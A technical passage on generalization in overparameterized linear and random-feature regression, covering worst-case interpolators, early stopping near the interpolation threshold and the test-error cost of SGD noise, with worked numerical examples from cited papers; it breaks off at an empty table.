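On each training input, the contributions of the million junk weights add up to exactly the error that ridge regression leaves in fitting the label, typically about 1. Each junk weight is only about 0.01 in size, and the squared norm of all of them together is about 99. On a new input, their contributions mostly cancel, and the sum has a variance of only 0.001. The total excess risk is about 0.011, of which 0.01 comes from noise in the ten signal weights.

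### The worst exact fit of a given norm

A null-space vector does serious harm only if it changes the signal weights. The junk weights must then cancel the effect of that change on the predictions at all 1,000 training inputs. Changing one signal weight by $h$ changes these predictions by a total squared amount of about $nh^2$. Cancelling this takes junk weights with a squared norm of about $nh^2/\lambda$, which is $100h^2$ here. So at most about 1% of a null-space vector's squared length can lie in the signal coordinates.

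Zhou and colleagues define the largest possible cost per unit of squared length,

$$\kappa = \max_{\|v\|=1,\; Xv=0} v^\top \Sigma v,$$

and show that it approaches $\lambda/n$. The squared norm of $w_{MN}$ grows like $\sigma^2 n/\lambda$, because fitting more noise takes longer weights. The product of the two tends to $\sigma^2$, so the worst null-space vector adds $(\alpha^2-1)\sigma^2$. Their Theorem 4.1 states the result: in the limit, the worst expected test error among exact fits with norm at most $\alpha$ times the minimum is

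$$\alpha^2\sigma^2.$$

The worst test error grows as $\alpha^2$. A solution whose norm is 10% above the minimum has a test error of at most $1.21\sigma^2$, compared with the noise floor, $\sigma^2$, for the minimum-norm solution.

With only 1,000 examples, the worst case is somewhat higher because the training inputs cover some signal directions less well than others, so $\kappa$ is about 0.012 instead of 0.01. With $\alpha=1.1$, the worst vector adds about 0.25. The interaction between $v$ and the error already in $w_{MN}$ can add as much as 0.1 more, but this term vanishes as $n$ grows.

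The theorem also covers solutions whose norm exceeds the minimum by no more than a constant. Their excess risk still goes to zero as the minimum norm grows. If the minimum norm is 10, a norm one unit larger is 10% larger and allows an excess risk of $0.21\sigma^2$. If the minimum norm is 100, one extra unit allows only $0.02\sigma^2$.

### Low norm and exact fit are both necessary

A low norm alone does not guarantee a low test error. In the example, the zero vector has the smallest possible norm but an excess risk of 1. A vector of norm 10 along one signal coordinate has the same norm as $w_{MN}$ and a test error of about 100.

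A low norm also doesn't ensure that the training error is close to the test error. In the signal direction where the 1,000 inputs vary least, their sample variance is about 0.83 instead of 1. Weights of length 10 in that direction have a training error near 83 and a test error near 100. Zhou and colleagues prove that the largest gap between the two errors, among all weights with norm at most that of $w_{MN}$, grows without limit as $n$ increases.

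An exact fit alone doesn't guarantee a low test error either, as the two-weight example showed. If we change a signal weight by 10 and cancel the change on the training data with junk-feature weights whose squared norm is 10,000, the training error stays at zero but the test error rises by about 100.

Zhou and colleagues show that the norm condition can't be replaced with a list of all the solutions that training typically returns, because training and test error are not close for each of them. Flipping the sign of every junk coordinate in a training set gives another set that is exactly as probable, and its minimum-norm solution has the same norm and the same test error, about $\sigma^2$. But on the original training set, this solution's junk weights push every prediction the wrong way. Its errors there are twice those of ridge regression, and its training error is about $4\sigma^2$. The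 gap between training and test error is therefore about $3\sigma^2$, whereas a proof that exact fits reach the noise floor needs to bound the gap by $\sigma^2$. Requiring an exact fit to the original training set excludes the flipped solution.

### Other input distributions

Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a similar bound holds well beyond junk features. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved it for Gaussian inputs with any covariance matrix. With high probability, every exact fit with norm at most $B$ has a test error of at most about

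$$\frac{B^2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{n},$$

provided that $B$ is at least $\|w^*\|$. The trace is the average squared length of an input.

Their proof uses a comparison theorem for Gaussian processes, which replaces the random matrix of inputs with a pair of random vectors. After this replacement, the requirement that $w$ fits all $n$ examples becomes, approximately,

$$\text{test error of } w \;\le\; \frac{\langle g,\, w-w^*\rangle^2}{n},$$

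where $g$ is a random vector with the same distribution as an input. Weights of length $B$ have an inner product with $g$ of at most $B\|g\|$, and the bound follows because the part involving $w^*$ is usually negligible.

In the junk-features example with $B=11$, the formula gives 2.42, twice the limiting value of 1.21. Half of the trace comes from the ten signal coordinates. A refined version of the bound leaves out such strong directions if they are few compared with $n$, which reduces the trace from 20 to 10 and gives 1.21 before a correction factor. That factor contains a constant that Koehler and colleagues show to be at most 66. If the constant were that large, the guarantee would not apply to this example below roughly 100,000 training examples. The result is useful in the limit, where the correction disappears.

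The same method works for other norms. Koehler and colleagues apply it to the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights and show that its excess risk also goes to zero with junk features. For this to happen, the number of junk features must grow faster than exponentially in $n$.

### Random features

Yang, Bai and Mei (2021), in *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, studied a random-feature model that learns a linear function of the input. They let the input dimension $d$, the number of examples and the number of features grow in proportion. They derived formulas for the largest excess of test error over training error among all weights in a norm ball, the largest test error among exact fits in that ball, and the test error of the minimum-norm solution. Their proof assumes two properties of the random matrices that they expect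 to hold but did not prove.

They evaluated the formulas numerically for infinitely many features to find how each quantity changes with $m=n/d$, the number of examples per input dimension. The ball's squared radius was 1.5 times the minimum squared norm, so its radius was about 22% above the minimum norm.

| Labels | Largest test-minus-training error in the ball | Worst exact fit | Minimum-norm solution |
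|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | falls as $m^{-1/2}$ | falls as $m^{-1}$ | falls as $m^{-2}$ |
| With noise (noise variance subtracted) | grows as $m^{1/2}$ | stays constant | falls as $m^{-1}$ |

Ten times as many noiseless examples therefore cut the error of the worst exact fit by a factor of 10 and that of the minimum-norm solution by a factor of 100. With noisy labels, more data never bring the error of the worst exact fit down to the noise floor. This is consistent with the theorem for junk features, where a norm 22% above the minimum also allows an excess error of $0.5\sigma^2$ that does not shrink with more data. Koehler and colleagues point out that the excess in the random-feature model may also vanish if the radius of the ball shrinks towards the minimum norm.

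The ridge argument explains the last two columns. The non-linear part of the activation function behaves like junk features and acts as a fixed penalty, so the worst null-space direction adds about $1/m$ to the test error per unit of squared length. Without noise, the minimum norm stays bounded, and the worst exact fit adds about $1/m$. With noise, the minimum squared norm grows in proportion to $m$, which cancels the $1/m$, so the added error does not shrink as $m$ grows. The minimum-norm solution has only the errors of ridge regression, which are of order $1/m^2$ from shrinkage and $1/m$ from noise.

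Yang and colleagues checked the formulas at a realistic size by running 20 simulations with 500 features, 300 samples, inputs of dimension 200 and noiseless labels. In each one, they solved an optimisation problem to find the exact fit with the highest test error for its norm. Finding that solution requires knowing the true function, which a training algorithm does not have access to.

### Worst case and typical case

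If $v$ instead points in a random direction of the null space, it adds test error that averages $\|v\|^2$ times the mean input variance per null-space direction, as with a random start. That variance is about 0.00001 in the junk-features example, roughly a thousandth of $\kappa$. With $\alpha=1.1$, $\|v\|^2$ is 21, so a random perturbation adds about 0.0002 on average. Individual draws differ from this average by at most about 0.0001.

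| Norm relative to the minimum | Length of $v$ | Added by the worst $v$ (large-sample limit) | Added by a random $v$ (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.4 | 0.02 | 0.00002 |
| 1.1 | 4.6 | 0.21 | 0.0002 |
| 1.5 | 11.2 | 1.25 | 0.0013 |
| 2 | 17.3 | 3 | 0.003 |

Even when a random perturbation brings the norm to twice the minimum, it adds less than 0.011 to the test error, which is how far the minimum-norm solution already is above the noise floor. The worst perturbation of the same length gives the model a much higher test error than always predicting zero.

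Gradient descent is unlikely to end near the worst case. The null-space component of its solution comes from the initial weights. For that component to equal the worst vector of length 4.6, the initial signal weights would need an error of more than 40, while the true weights have norm 1. Training removes about 99% of any error in the signal weights, because the training inputs vary strongly in those directions.

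A random perturbation is harmless here because almost all null-space directions have tiny variance. In the isotropic problem with 1,000 weights and 500 examples, every direction has variance 1. The minimum-norm solution has a squared norm of about 0.75, so a solution with a 10% larger norm can differ from it by a vector $v$ with $\|v\|^2=0.16$. A random $v$ of this size raises the excess risk from 0.75 to 0.91. In this problem, the alignment of $v$ with the error in $w_{MN}$ matters more than the length of $v$. The excess risk is 1.47 for the worst direction and about 0.35 for the best.

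### A better exact fit than the minimum-norm one

Some exact fits therefore beat the minimum-norm solution, but choosing one normally requires the unknown $w^*$. Zhou and colleagues show that, for Gaussian inputs, the excess risk of an exact fit averages at least $\sigma^2 n/(d-n-1)$, even if the fit is chosen with knowledge of $w^*$ and the noise in every label. This lower bound is 0.25 in the isotropic problem and 0.001 in the junk-features example.

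The training data give no reason to prefer the Euclidean norm. Vaswani, Babanezhad and colleagues (2020), in *To Each Optimizer a Norm, To Each Norm its Generalization*, prove that every exact fit is the shortest one in some quadratic norm, which weights directions unequally. They looked for a better norm by minimising an upper bound on the excess risk. Without label noise, they found no norm that improves on the Euclidean one for all true weights, even if the covariance matrix is known. With noise, the bound improved, but the test error in their experiments did not.

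Oravkin and Rebeschini (2021), in *On Optimal Interpolation in Linear Regression*, took a different approach. They treat the true weights as random with mean zero and look for the exact fit with the lowest average risk, among those that depend linearly on the labels and may use $\Sigma$ and the ratio of signal to noise. If each true weight has variance $r^2/d$, the solution has two steps. The first is ridge regression,

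$$w_R = X^\top\Big(XX^\top + \frac{d\sigma^2}{r^2}I\Big)^{-1}y.$$

The second adds the correction that fits the remaining errors at the lowest cost in test error:

$$w_O = w_R + \Sigma^{-1}X^\top(X\Sigma^{-1}X^\top)^{-1}(y-Xw_R).$$

The minimum-norm solution instead fits those errors with the shortest correction. The ridge penalty goes to zero as the noise does. In that limit, ridge regression fits the labels exactly, and $w_O$ becomes $w_{MN}$.

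With noise the two can differ by any factor. In Oravkin and Rebeschini's example there are twice as many weights as examples, and half of the coordinates have variance 1 while the other half have a small variance $\rho$. The strong coordinates are then exactly as numerous as the examples, as at the interpolation threshold. The minimum-norm solution fits the noise mostly with these coordinates, because the weak ones need longer weights for the same effect. For large $n$, the noise adds

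$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho}}+\sqrt{\rho}\right)$$

to its excess risk, which goes to infinity as $\rho$ goes to zero.

With $r^2=\sigma^2=1$ and $\rho=0.01$, the minimum-norm solution has an excess risk of about 5.1. Gradient descent from zero with each step multiplied by $\Sigma^{-1}$ reaches an exact fit whose norm is more than twice the minimum, but whose excess risk is about 1.25. The optimal exact fit does at least as well. All three do worse than always predicting zero, which has an excess risk of about 0.5, because no exact fit can have an average excess risk below 1 here.

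Multiplying the steps by $\Sigma^{-1}$ does not always reduce the excess risk. If the strong coordinates have variance 100 and the weak ones variance 1, the method has an excess risk of about 26 when it starts from zero, compared with about 10 for the minimum-norm solution. It reaches the optimal exact fit if it starts from $w_R$ instead, so the result depends on the starting point as well as the change to the steps.

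In practice $\Sigma$ is unknown, and the sample covariance matrix can't replace it, because multiplying the steps by the inverse of $X^\top X/n$ plus a multiple of the identity keeps them in the row space, so the run still ends at the minimum-norm solution. Oravkin and Rebeschini instead estimated $\Sigma$ with the graphical lasso, which assumes that the inverse of the covariance matrix has few non-zero entries, and chose the signal-to-noise ratio by cross-validation. With 3,000 examples, their exact fit predicted almost as well as the optimal one. The true covariance matrices in these two examples were diagonal, which suits the graphical lasso, and they give no guarantee for general covariance matrices.

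## Stopping early when parameters equal data points

Gradient descent that starts from zero weights converges toward the minimum-norm solution, but every real run stops after a finite number of steps. The resulting difference in test error is often small. It becomes very large at the interpolation threshold, where the minimum-norm solution can have an enormous test error while the weights after a million steps predict well.

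### The path in each direction

Take a random-feature model with $m$ features and $n$ examples. Let $\Phi$ be the $n \times m$ matrix that holds the value of every feature on every training example, and let $a$ be the vector of trained weights. Gradient flow starts at $a=0$ and follows

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -\frac{1}{mn}\,\Phi^\top(\Phi a - y).$$

The factor $1/(mn)$ only sets the unit of time. The singular value decomposition splits $\Phi$ into separate pieces,

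$$\Phi = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top,$$

where the $u_i$ are orthogonal unit vectors with one entry per example, the $v_i$ are orthogonal unit vectors with one entry per weight, and the numbers $s_i \ge 0$ are the singular values. A small $s_i$ means that the training examples hardly vary along $v_i$.

Write $c_i = v_i^\top a$ for the weight along $v_i$. Multiplying the flow equation by $v_i^\top$ removes all the other directions:

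$$\frac{dc_i}{dt} = -\frac{s_i^2}{mn}\left(c_i - \frac{u_i^\top y}{s_i}\right).$$

The weight therefore approaches $u_i^\top y/s_i$ exponentially, and for non-zero $s_i$ the solution is

$$c_i(t) = \frac{1-e^{-s_i^2 t/(mn)}}{s_i}\; u_i^\top y.$$

As $t$ grows, the exponential vanishes and the weights converge to the minimum-norm solution. The final weight is proportional to $1/s_i$ and takes a time of about $mn/s_i^2$ to reach. A singular value ten times smaller therefore gives a final weight ten times larger, which takes a hundred times longer to reach.

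Suppose $m=n=500$, and compare a direction with singular value 50 to one with singular value 0.005. In both, let $u_i^\top y = 1$.

| Time $t$ | Weight where $s=50$ | Weight where $s=0.005$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | 0.02 | 0.00002 |
| $10^6$ | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| $10^8$ | 0.02 | 2 |
| $10^{10}$ | 0.02 | 126 |
| infinite | 0.02 | 200 |

Leaving out the weak direction would increase mean squared training error by 0.002. Fitting it takes a weight of 200. This weight has little effect on predictions for the training examples, because they barely vary along that direction, but fresh inputs may vary more. If fresh inputs typically have a component of 0.05 there, the weak direction shifts their predictions by 0.001 at $t=10^6$ and by 10 at the end of training.

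Tiny singular values appear when $m$ and $n$ are nearly equal. With 500 weights and 499 examples, some direction in weight space is always orthogonal to every example. The 500th example usually has only a small component along that direction, and the model can fit the last label only by changing its weights along it.

### From a million steps to a hundred million

Ma, Wu and E (2020), in *The Slow Deterioration of the Generalization Error of the Random Feature Model*, showed that gradient descent takes a long time to reach the high test error of the minimum-norm solution. They trained random-feature models with ReLU units and varying numbers of features on 500 images of the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The test error of the minimum-norm solution peaked sharply at about 500 features. When they started gradient descent from zero and stopped it after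 a million iterations, the test error fell as features were added, with only a very small bump at 500.

The curves for 10,000 and 100,000 iterations were similarly well behaved, and the peak appeared only from about $10^8$ iterations. The stopping time therefore did not need careful tuning.

Their second experiment used synthetic inputs drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in 10 dimensions, with 500 examples and 500 ReLU features. The labels were noiseless values of the target function. Because the gradient-flow formula is explicit, they could compute the test error at any time without running gradient descent. The test error stayed low from $t \approx 10$ to $t \approx 10^6$, and approached that of the minimum-norm solution only after $t = 10^9$.

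The peak shrinks quickly on either side of the threshold. With 10% more or 10% fewer features than examples, the minimum-norm solution had much lower test error than at the threshold. With half or twice as many features as examples, its test error was only a few times the lowest error along the training path. With about $\sqrt n$ or $n^2$ features for $n$ examples, Ma and colleagues saw no appreciable overfitting.

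The smallest singular value explains this pattern. For a matrix with independent random entries and $m \le n$, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of $\Phi\Phi^\top$ is proportional to $(1-\sqrt{m/n})^2$ in the large-size limit; for $m>n$, $n/m$ replaces $m/n$. This limiting eigenvalue is about 33 times smaller at $m/n=0.9$ than at $m/n=0.5$, and it is zero at the threshold, where finite matrices have a tiny positive value. Ma and colleagues found that the formula describes ReLU features well near $m=n$.

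Similarly, Advani and Saxe had earlier found that overtraining in two-layer networks was worst when the number of free parameters roughly matched the number of examples.

### A bound that grows as the square root of time

Ma and colleagues also proved a bound on how fast the test error can grow. The factor $(1-e^{-s^2t/(mn)})/s$ is at most $1/s$, and also at most $st/(mn)$ because $1-e^{-z} \le z$. These bounds are equal at $s=\sqrt{mn/t}$, so the factor is at most $\sqrt{t/(mn)}$ however small the singular value $s$ is.

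The label vector has length about $\sqrt n\,\|f^*\|$, where $\|f^*\|$ is the root-mean-square size of the target function. The feature vector of an input has length about $\sqrt m\,\varphi_{\text{rms}}$, where $\varphi_{\text{rms}}$ is the root-mean-square feature value. Multiplying the three gives

$$\|f_t\| \;\lesssim\; \varphi_{\text{rms}}\,\|f^*\|\,\sqrt t$$

for the model's predictions $f_t$ on fresh inputs. The exact theorem assumes that the target and the features are bounded, and it adds corrections that shrink as $m$ and $n$ grow. A corollary covers the error directly: if the root-mean-square error is small at some time $t_0$, it can grow afterwards by at most a constant times $\sqrt{t-t_0}$.

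In simulations with 500 examples and many numbers of features, almost all the test-error curves lay below a single multiple of $\sqrt t$ after the initial descent. Runs with a higher final error always took longer to reach it.

The theorem's constant is very loose, though. In the synthetic experiment, $\varphi_{\text{rms}}^2 = 1/20$, so the bound already allows predictions as large as the target at $t=20$. At $t=10^6$, it allows predictions more than 200 times larger than the target, but the measured test error was still low.

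The bound is loose because it allows the whole label vector to lie along whichever direction is worst at time $t$. The labels of a smooth target function lie mostly along the directions with large singular values, which gradient descent fits early. Little of the label vector is left to fit along the directions with small singular values.

A sharper theorem uses this fact and assumes that $m=n$, that the target is exactly the function the features learn fastest, and that the leading singular vectors of $\Phi$ are close to their infinite-data limits. Under these assumptions, the test error falls exponentially, stays low, and finally rises. If the singular values also decay fast enough, the squared error is of order $1/\sqrt n$ for all times between $c\log n$ and $c\,n^{1/4}$, with the same constant $c$ at both ends. For 500 examples this interval is empty, because $\log n$ is 6.2 and $n^{1/4}$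 is 4.7. The interval is nonempty only above about 5,500 examples, but the experiment with 500 had a low-error plateau spanning five powers of ten.

### The height of the peak

Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, derived the test error of random-feature ridge regression in the limit where $m$, $n$ and the input dimension $d$ grow in proportion, then took the ridge penalty to zero. They conjectured, but did not prove, that the minimum-norm solution has the same limiting error.

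Mei and Montanari found that random features, unlike plain linear regression, produce an infinite peak in test error even without label noise. A finite set of random features cannot reproduce a linear target exactly, and the part it misses acts like noise. If the target also has a non-linear part, the model cannot learn any of it in this limit, and that part raises the peak as label noise does.

Their general formula is long, but it simplifies in special cases. Take ReLU features, three examples per input dimension and a linear target scaled so that always predicting zero has an error of 1. Write $r=m/d$. For more features than examples, which means $r>3$, the excess risk is approximately

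$$\frac{0.35+0.028\,r \;+\; \sigma^2\,(2.03+0.32\,r)}{r-3}.$$

It grows in inverse proportion to the distance from the threshold. Below the threshold, the noise adds $\sigma^2 m/(n-m)$, as in ordinary least squares.

| Features per example, $m/n$ | Excess risk without label noise | Added per unit of noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 9.0 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |
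| 1.01 | 14.5 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.43 |

Without noise, a model with 10% more features than examples still does worse than always predicting zero, while one with twice as many does about six times better.

A ridge penalty lowers the peak in test error. When Mei and Montanari evaluated their formula with the best penalty for each number of features, the peak disappeared and the error fell steadily as features were added.

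Bodin and Macris (2021), in *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents*, computed the test error of the same kind of model at every time along gradient flow. Their derivation assumes that certain random quantities settle to fixed values in large systems, and simulations matched the results. In their main example, with random starting weights, some label noise and a very small ridge penalty, the test error at the threshold dips between $t=1$ and $t=10$, before the peak develops, and the peak is clear by $t=10^{10}$. Their unit of time is about $n$ times longer than the one used above.

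With twice as many features as examples, noisy labels and large random starting weights, the test error can fall, rise and stay high for a long time, then fall again. A run that stops while the error is high does worse than one that continues until the second fall, but that fall takes exponentially longer to arrive.

### Early stopping compared with ridge regression

Ridge regression and early stopping both shrink the fit most in directions where $X^\top X/n$ has small eigenvalues. Let $q$ be the eigenvalue in some direction divided by the ridge penalty $\lambda$. Ridge regression fits a fraction $q/(1+q)$ of the labels' component in that direction. Gradient flow on the mean squared error, stopped at time $1/\lambda$, fits a fraction $1-e^{-q}$. For $q=0.1$ the fractions are 0.091 and 0.095, for $q=1$ they are 0.50 and 0.63, and for $q=10$ they are 0.91 and 0.99995.

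These formulas imply that the fraction gradient flow fits is at most 1.30 times the fraction ridge fits, so its noise variance is at most $1.30^2 \approx 1.69$ times ridge's. The fraction gradient flow leaves unfitted, $e^{-q}$, is at most ridge's, $1/(1+q)$. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) used these bounds in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* to prove that, at matched times, the risk of gradient flow (its expected squared distance from the true weights) is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression, with no assumptions on the inputs.

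For test error, they proved the same bound only on average over a distribution of true weights with no preferred direction. Test error weights directions by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, whose eigenvectors generally differ from those of the training data, so the comparison no longer works one direction at a time.

Wu and colleagues extended the comparison to true weights that do favour some directions. For every sample size and every penalty $\lambda \ge 0$, zero included, they showed that some stopping time keeps the excess risk of gradient descent within a constant factor of ridge regression's. Their theorem averages over the label noise and holds with high probability over the training inputs. It assumes that:

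- the input coordinates, after multiplication by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, are independent and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's;
- the noise has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ for every input;
- the signal variance $w^{*\top}\Sigma w^*$ is at most $b\sigma^2$ for some constant $b$;
- the true weights are random, with uncorrelated components along the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$;
- gradient descent starts at zero, with a step size no larger than one over the largest eigenvalue of $X^\top X/n$.

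The constant factor depends only on the tails of the inputs and on $b$, and it can exceed 1.69. The fourth assumption is technical. Wu and colleagues can drop it if each input coordinate has a symmetric distribution and ridge's risk is also averaged over the training inputs.

The stopping time in the proof depends on the effective dimension, which measures how many directions contribute noise. If this number is a small fraction of $n$, gradient descent stops after $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, where $\eta$ is the step size, and the upper bound on its excess risk matches the lower bound for ridge regression. Otherwise, ridge regression has an excess risk of at least a fixed fraction of $\sigma^2$. Gradient descent can then stop at step zero, because the zero vector has an excess risk of at most $b\sigma^2$.

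With zero penalty, $1/(\eta\lambda)$ is infinite, and the proof uses either gradient descent run until it reaches the minimum-norm solution or no training at all. At the threshold, when inputs vary equally in all directions, the effective dimension equals $n$, so the proof uses no training. This guarantees that stopping early can avoid the peak, but it does not explain the long period of low error in the experiments.

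The theorem is more informative when the penalty is positive. With the best penalty, it shows that gradient descent stopped at a suitable time comes within a constant factor of optimally tuned ridge regression. It does not directly cover random-feature models, because their features are functions of the same inputs and so do not satisfy the independence assumption.

Ridge regression has no matching guarantee against gradient descent. Suppose the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ fall as $i^{-2}$ and the true weights are concentrated heavily on the leading eigenvectors. For one such class of problems, the excess risk of gradient descent falls as $n^{-8/9}$, while that of ridge regression can fall no faster than $n^{-4/5}$, even with the best penalty. Ignoring constants, this is a factor of about 3.4 at a million examples. Ridge regression does worse because a penalty strong enough to limit the error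 from noise also noticeably shrinks the weights along the leading eigenvectors, whereas gradient descent fits them almost completely.

### When stopping helps away from the threshold

Stopping early can also matter when a model has far more parameters than examples. *Towards Data-Algorithm Dependent Generalization* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) studies linear regression with infinitely many weights and eigenvalues that fall as $k^{-\alpha}$, for any $\alpha>1$. The minimum-norm solution does not overfit benignly in this setting, but the excess risk of gradient descent goes to zero if training stops after many more than $1/\eta$ steps and far fewer than $n/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $n$ is the number of examples. The range of good stopping times widens as $n$ grows. In a simulation with eigenvalues $1/i^2$, the final weights had more than 100 times the error of the best early-stopped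 weights.

*When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* by Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) gives an exact condition in a different setting. A kernel method, which corresponds to infinitely many random features, learns to sort inputs into two classes. A fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training labels is random, and the rest follow a linear rule. The number of examples grows in proportion to the input dimension.

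In this limit, the kernel splits into a linear part of strength $\mu_1^2$ and a non-linear part of strength $\mu_\star^2$. As with junk features, the non-linear part acts as a built-in ridge penalty, which rules out tiny eigenvalues. Gradient flow on the squared error reaches its lowest test error at a finite time exactly when

$$\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_\star} > \left(\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1\right)^{-1/2}.$$

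Otherwise the test error keeps falling until the model fits every label, including random ones. Stopping early then only strengthens a penalty that is already at least as strong as the best one. The condition does not depend on the number of examples per dimension.

The right-hand side is about 1.03 when 10% of the labels are random, and it never exceeds 1.33. The ratio on the left is about 1.66 for ReLU features, so stopping early always helps with these features in this model. The benefit can be small. For one kernel with a ratio of about 0.73, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová plot reductions in test error of a few tenths of a percentage point.

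They also trained image classifiers on 5,600 photographs of cats and dogs with correct labels and 1,400 photographs of cars with random labels. For a convolutional model with fixed random features, they computed gradient descent on the last layer through $10^{12}$ steps, and the test error on new cats and dogs eventually rose. Large, deep networks with all layers trained reached their lowest test error after fitting the random label of every car, and the error barely rose afterwards.

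The two results cover very different lengths of training. The deep networks trained for 82,500 updates and still had a positive squared training error at the end. If these networks learn some directions as slowly as the random-feature model does, their test error could still rise much later in training.

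## Many passes of SGD over the same data

In a linear model, SGD that starts from zero and reaches zero training error ends at the minimum-norm solution regardless of the noise in its updates. Before then, the noise raises the average test error. The common explanation for the low test error of neural networks, that this noise leads training to better solutions, therefore fails for linear models.

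### The average over random choices

Suppose SGD picks an example uniformly at random at every step, independently of earlier picks. The average SGD step is then the gradient descent step, which is linear in the weights, so the average weights obey the same rule:

$$\mathbb{E}[w_{t+1}] = \mathbb{E}[w_t] - \frac{\eta}{n}X^\top\big(X\,\mathbb{E}[w_t]-y\big).$$

If SGD and gradient descent start at the same point and use the same step size, then after the same number of steps, the SGD weights averaged over all possible sequences of sampled examples equal the gradient descent weights.

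The excess risk is a convex function. Its value at the average of several weight vectors is never higher than the average of its values at those vectors, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. On average, then, SGD has at least the excess risk of gradient descent. For squared error the difference is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w_t-\mathbb{E}w_t)^\top\,\Sigma\,(w_t-\mathbb{E}w_t)\big],$$

which measures how widely SGD runs scatter around their mean. Paquette, Adlam and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?*, gave this proof for a continuous-time version of SGD, which they compared with gradient flow at the same time. Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, apply it to SGD itself and call the difference the fluctuation error.

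In the earlier example, the inputs $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1)$ both have label 2. If training starts at zero with a step size of $\tfrac12$, the first SGD step goes to $(1,1,0)$ or $(0,1,1)$ with equal probability, while the first gradient descent step goes to their midpoint, $(\tfrac12,1,\tfrac12)$. If $\Sigma$ is the identity, the average excess risk after this step is $\tfrac12$ higher for SGD, whatever the true weights are. A single SGD run can still do better than gradient descent. For example, if the true weights are $(1,1,0)$, gradient descent has an excess risk of $\tfrac12$, while SGD has 0 in half of the runs and 2 in the other half.

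The proof uses a gradient that is linear in the weights and a test risk that is convex in them. It makes no assumption about the distribution of the test inputs, so it also covers test data from a different distribution than the training data, as Paquette and colleagues point out.

The proof requires independent picks, because the average of runs with shuffled epochs is not exactly the gradient descent run. The difference is largest in the first epoch, where $n$ independent picks miss about 37% of the examples and a shuffled pass misses none. The proof therefore does not rule out that a single shuffled pass beats gradient descent.

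### A stochastic differential equation for SGD

To find out how much the noise costs, Paquette and colleagues replaced SGD with a continuous process that has the same average motion and nearly the same noise. Write $S = X^\top X/n$ for the sample covariance matrix and $\hat R(w) = \|Xw-y\|^2/n$ for the training error. With time $t$ counted in SGD steps and no ridge penalty, the equation is

$$dW_t = -\frac{\eta}{n}X^\top(XW_t-y)\,dt \;+\; \eta\,\sqrt{\hat R(W_t)\,S}\;dB_t.$$

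Here $B_t$ is Brownian motion, a random walk in continuous time. Without the second term, this is gradient flow running at speed $\eta$.

The second term models the gradient noise. An SGD step on example $i$ moves the weights along $x_i$ by an amount proportional to $r_i$, the current error on that example. Over many steps, the random part of these moves has a covariance close to $\eta^2$ times the average of $r_i^2\,x_ix_i^\top$. The equation replaces each $r_i^2$ with the mean, $\hat R$, which gives $\eta^2\hat R\,S$.

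This replacement would be poor if a few examples accounted for most of the error in some direction. The theorem excludes this by requiring that the singular vectors $u_i$ of the data matrix spread over all examples, as they do for Gaussian inputs and for random features of Gaussian inputs with a linear target. Under these conditions, the training and test errors of a single SGD run stay close to those of the continuous process for any fixed number of epochs. The difference shrinks as a power of $d$, and the probability of a larger difference falls faster than any power of $d$. The number of examples may be much smaller or much larger than $d$, as long as each is at most a fixed power of the other. The full proof is in a companion paper, *Homogenization of SGD in high-dimensions* (2022).

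Unlike most approximations of its kind, this one does not need a tiny step size. Both errors also converge to deterministic curves as the dimension grows, so lucky runs like those in the three-weight example become very rare in large problems.

### How training error feeds the noise

The deterministic curve for the excess risk has two parts:

$$\mathcal{E}_{SGD}(t) = \mathcal{E}_{flow}(\eta t) \;+\; \eta^2\int_0^t \hat R_s\;\mathrm{tr}\big(S\,\Sigma\,e^{-2\eta S(t-s)}\big)\,ds.$$

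The first term is the excess risk of gradient flow at the same point of its path, and the integral adds up the noise from SGD. At step $s$, SGD adds noise in proportion to the training error $\hat R_s$. Later steps remove this noise, quickly in directions where the training inputs vary a lot and slowly where they vary little. The trace weights the noise left at step $t$ by its effect on test error. No factor in the integral can be negative, so SGD's excess risk is never lower than gradient flow's at the same point, and SGD overfits whenever gradient flow does.

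The training error follows the same kind of equation, with $S$ in place of $\Sigma$ in the trace. Noise raises the training error, which in turn produces more noise. This feedback stays bounded if the step size is constant and below $2/\mathrm{tr}(S)$. The trace is the average squared length of a training input, so this limit agrees with the one below which a step on a single example shrinks that example's error.

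In the long run, the training error and the added excess risk approach

$$\hat R_\infty = \frac{\hat R_{flow}}{1-\tfrac{\eta}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(S)}, \qquad \mathcal{E}_{SGD}-\mathcal{E}_{flow} \;\to\; \frac{\eta}{2}\,\hat R_\infty\,\mathrm{tr}(P\Sigma),$$

where $\hat R_{flow}$ is the training error that gradient flow ends with and $P$ projects onto the row space. With more weights than examples and no penalty, $\hat R_{flow}$ is zero. The noise then dies out even if the step size never shrinks, and SGD from zero has exactly the excess risk of the minimum-norm solution.

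If the training error cannot reach zero, SGD's noise persists. Suppose a model with one weight is trained on two examples. Both have input 1, and their labels are 0 and 2. The best weight is 1, which leaves a training error of 1. SGD with a step size of 0.1 keeps fluctuating around that weight with a variance of $0.1/1.9 \approx 0.053$, which matches the formula.

A larger example has isotropic Gaussian inputs, 500 weights, 1,000 examples and noise variance 0.25. No weight vector fits all the labels, and least squares has a single solution, with an excess risk of about 0.25. The step size limit is about 0.004.

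| Step size | Training error in the long run | Excess risk added by SGD noise | Total excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
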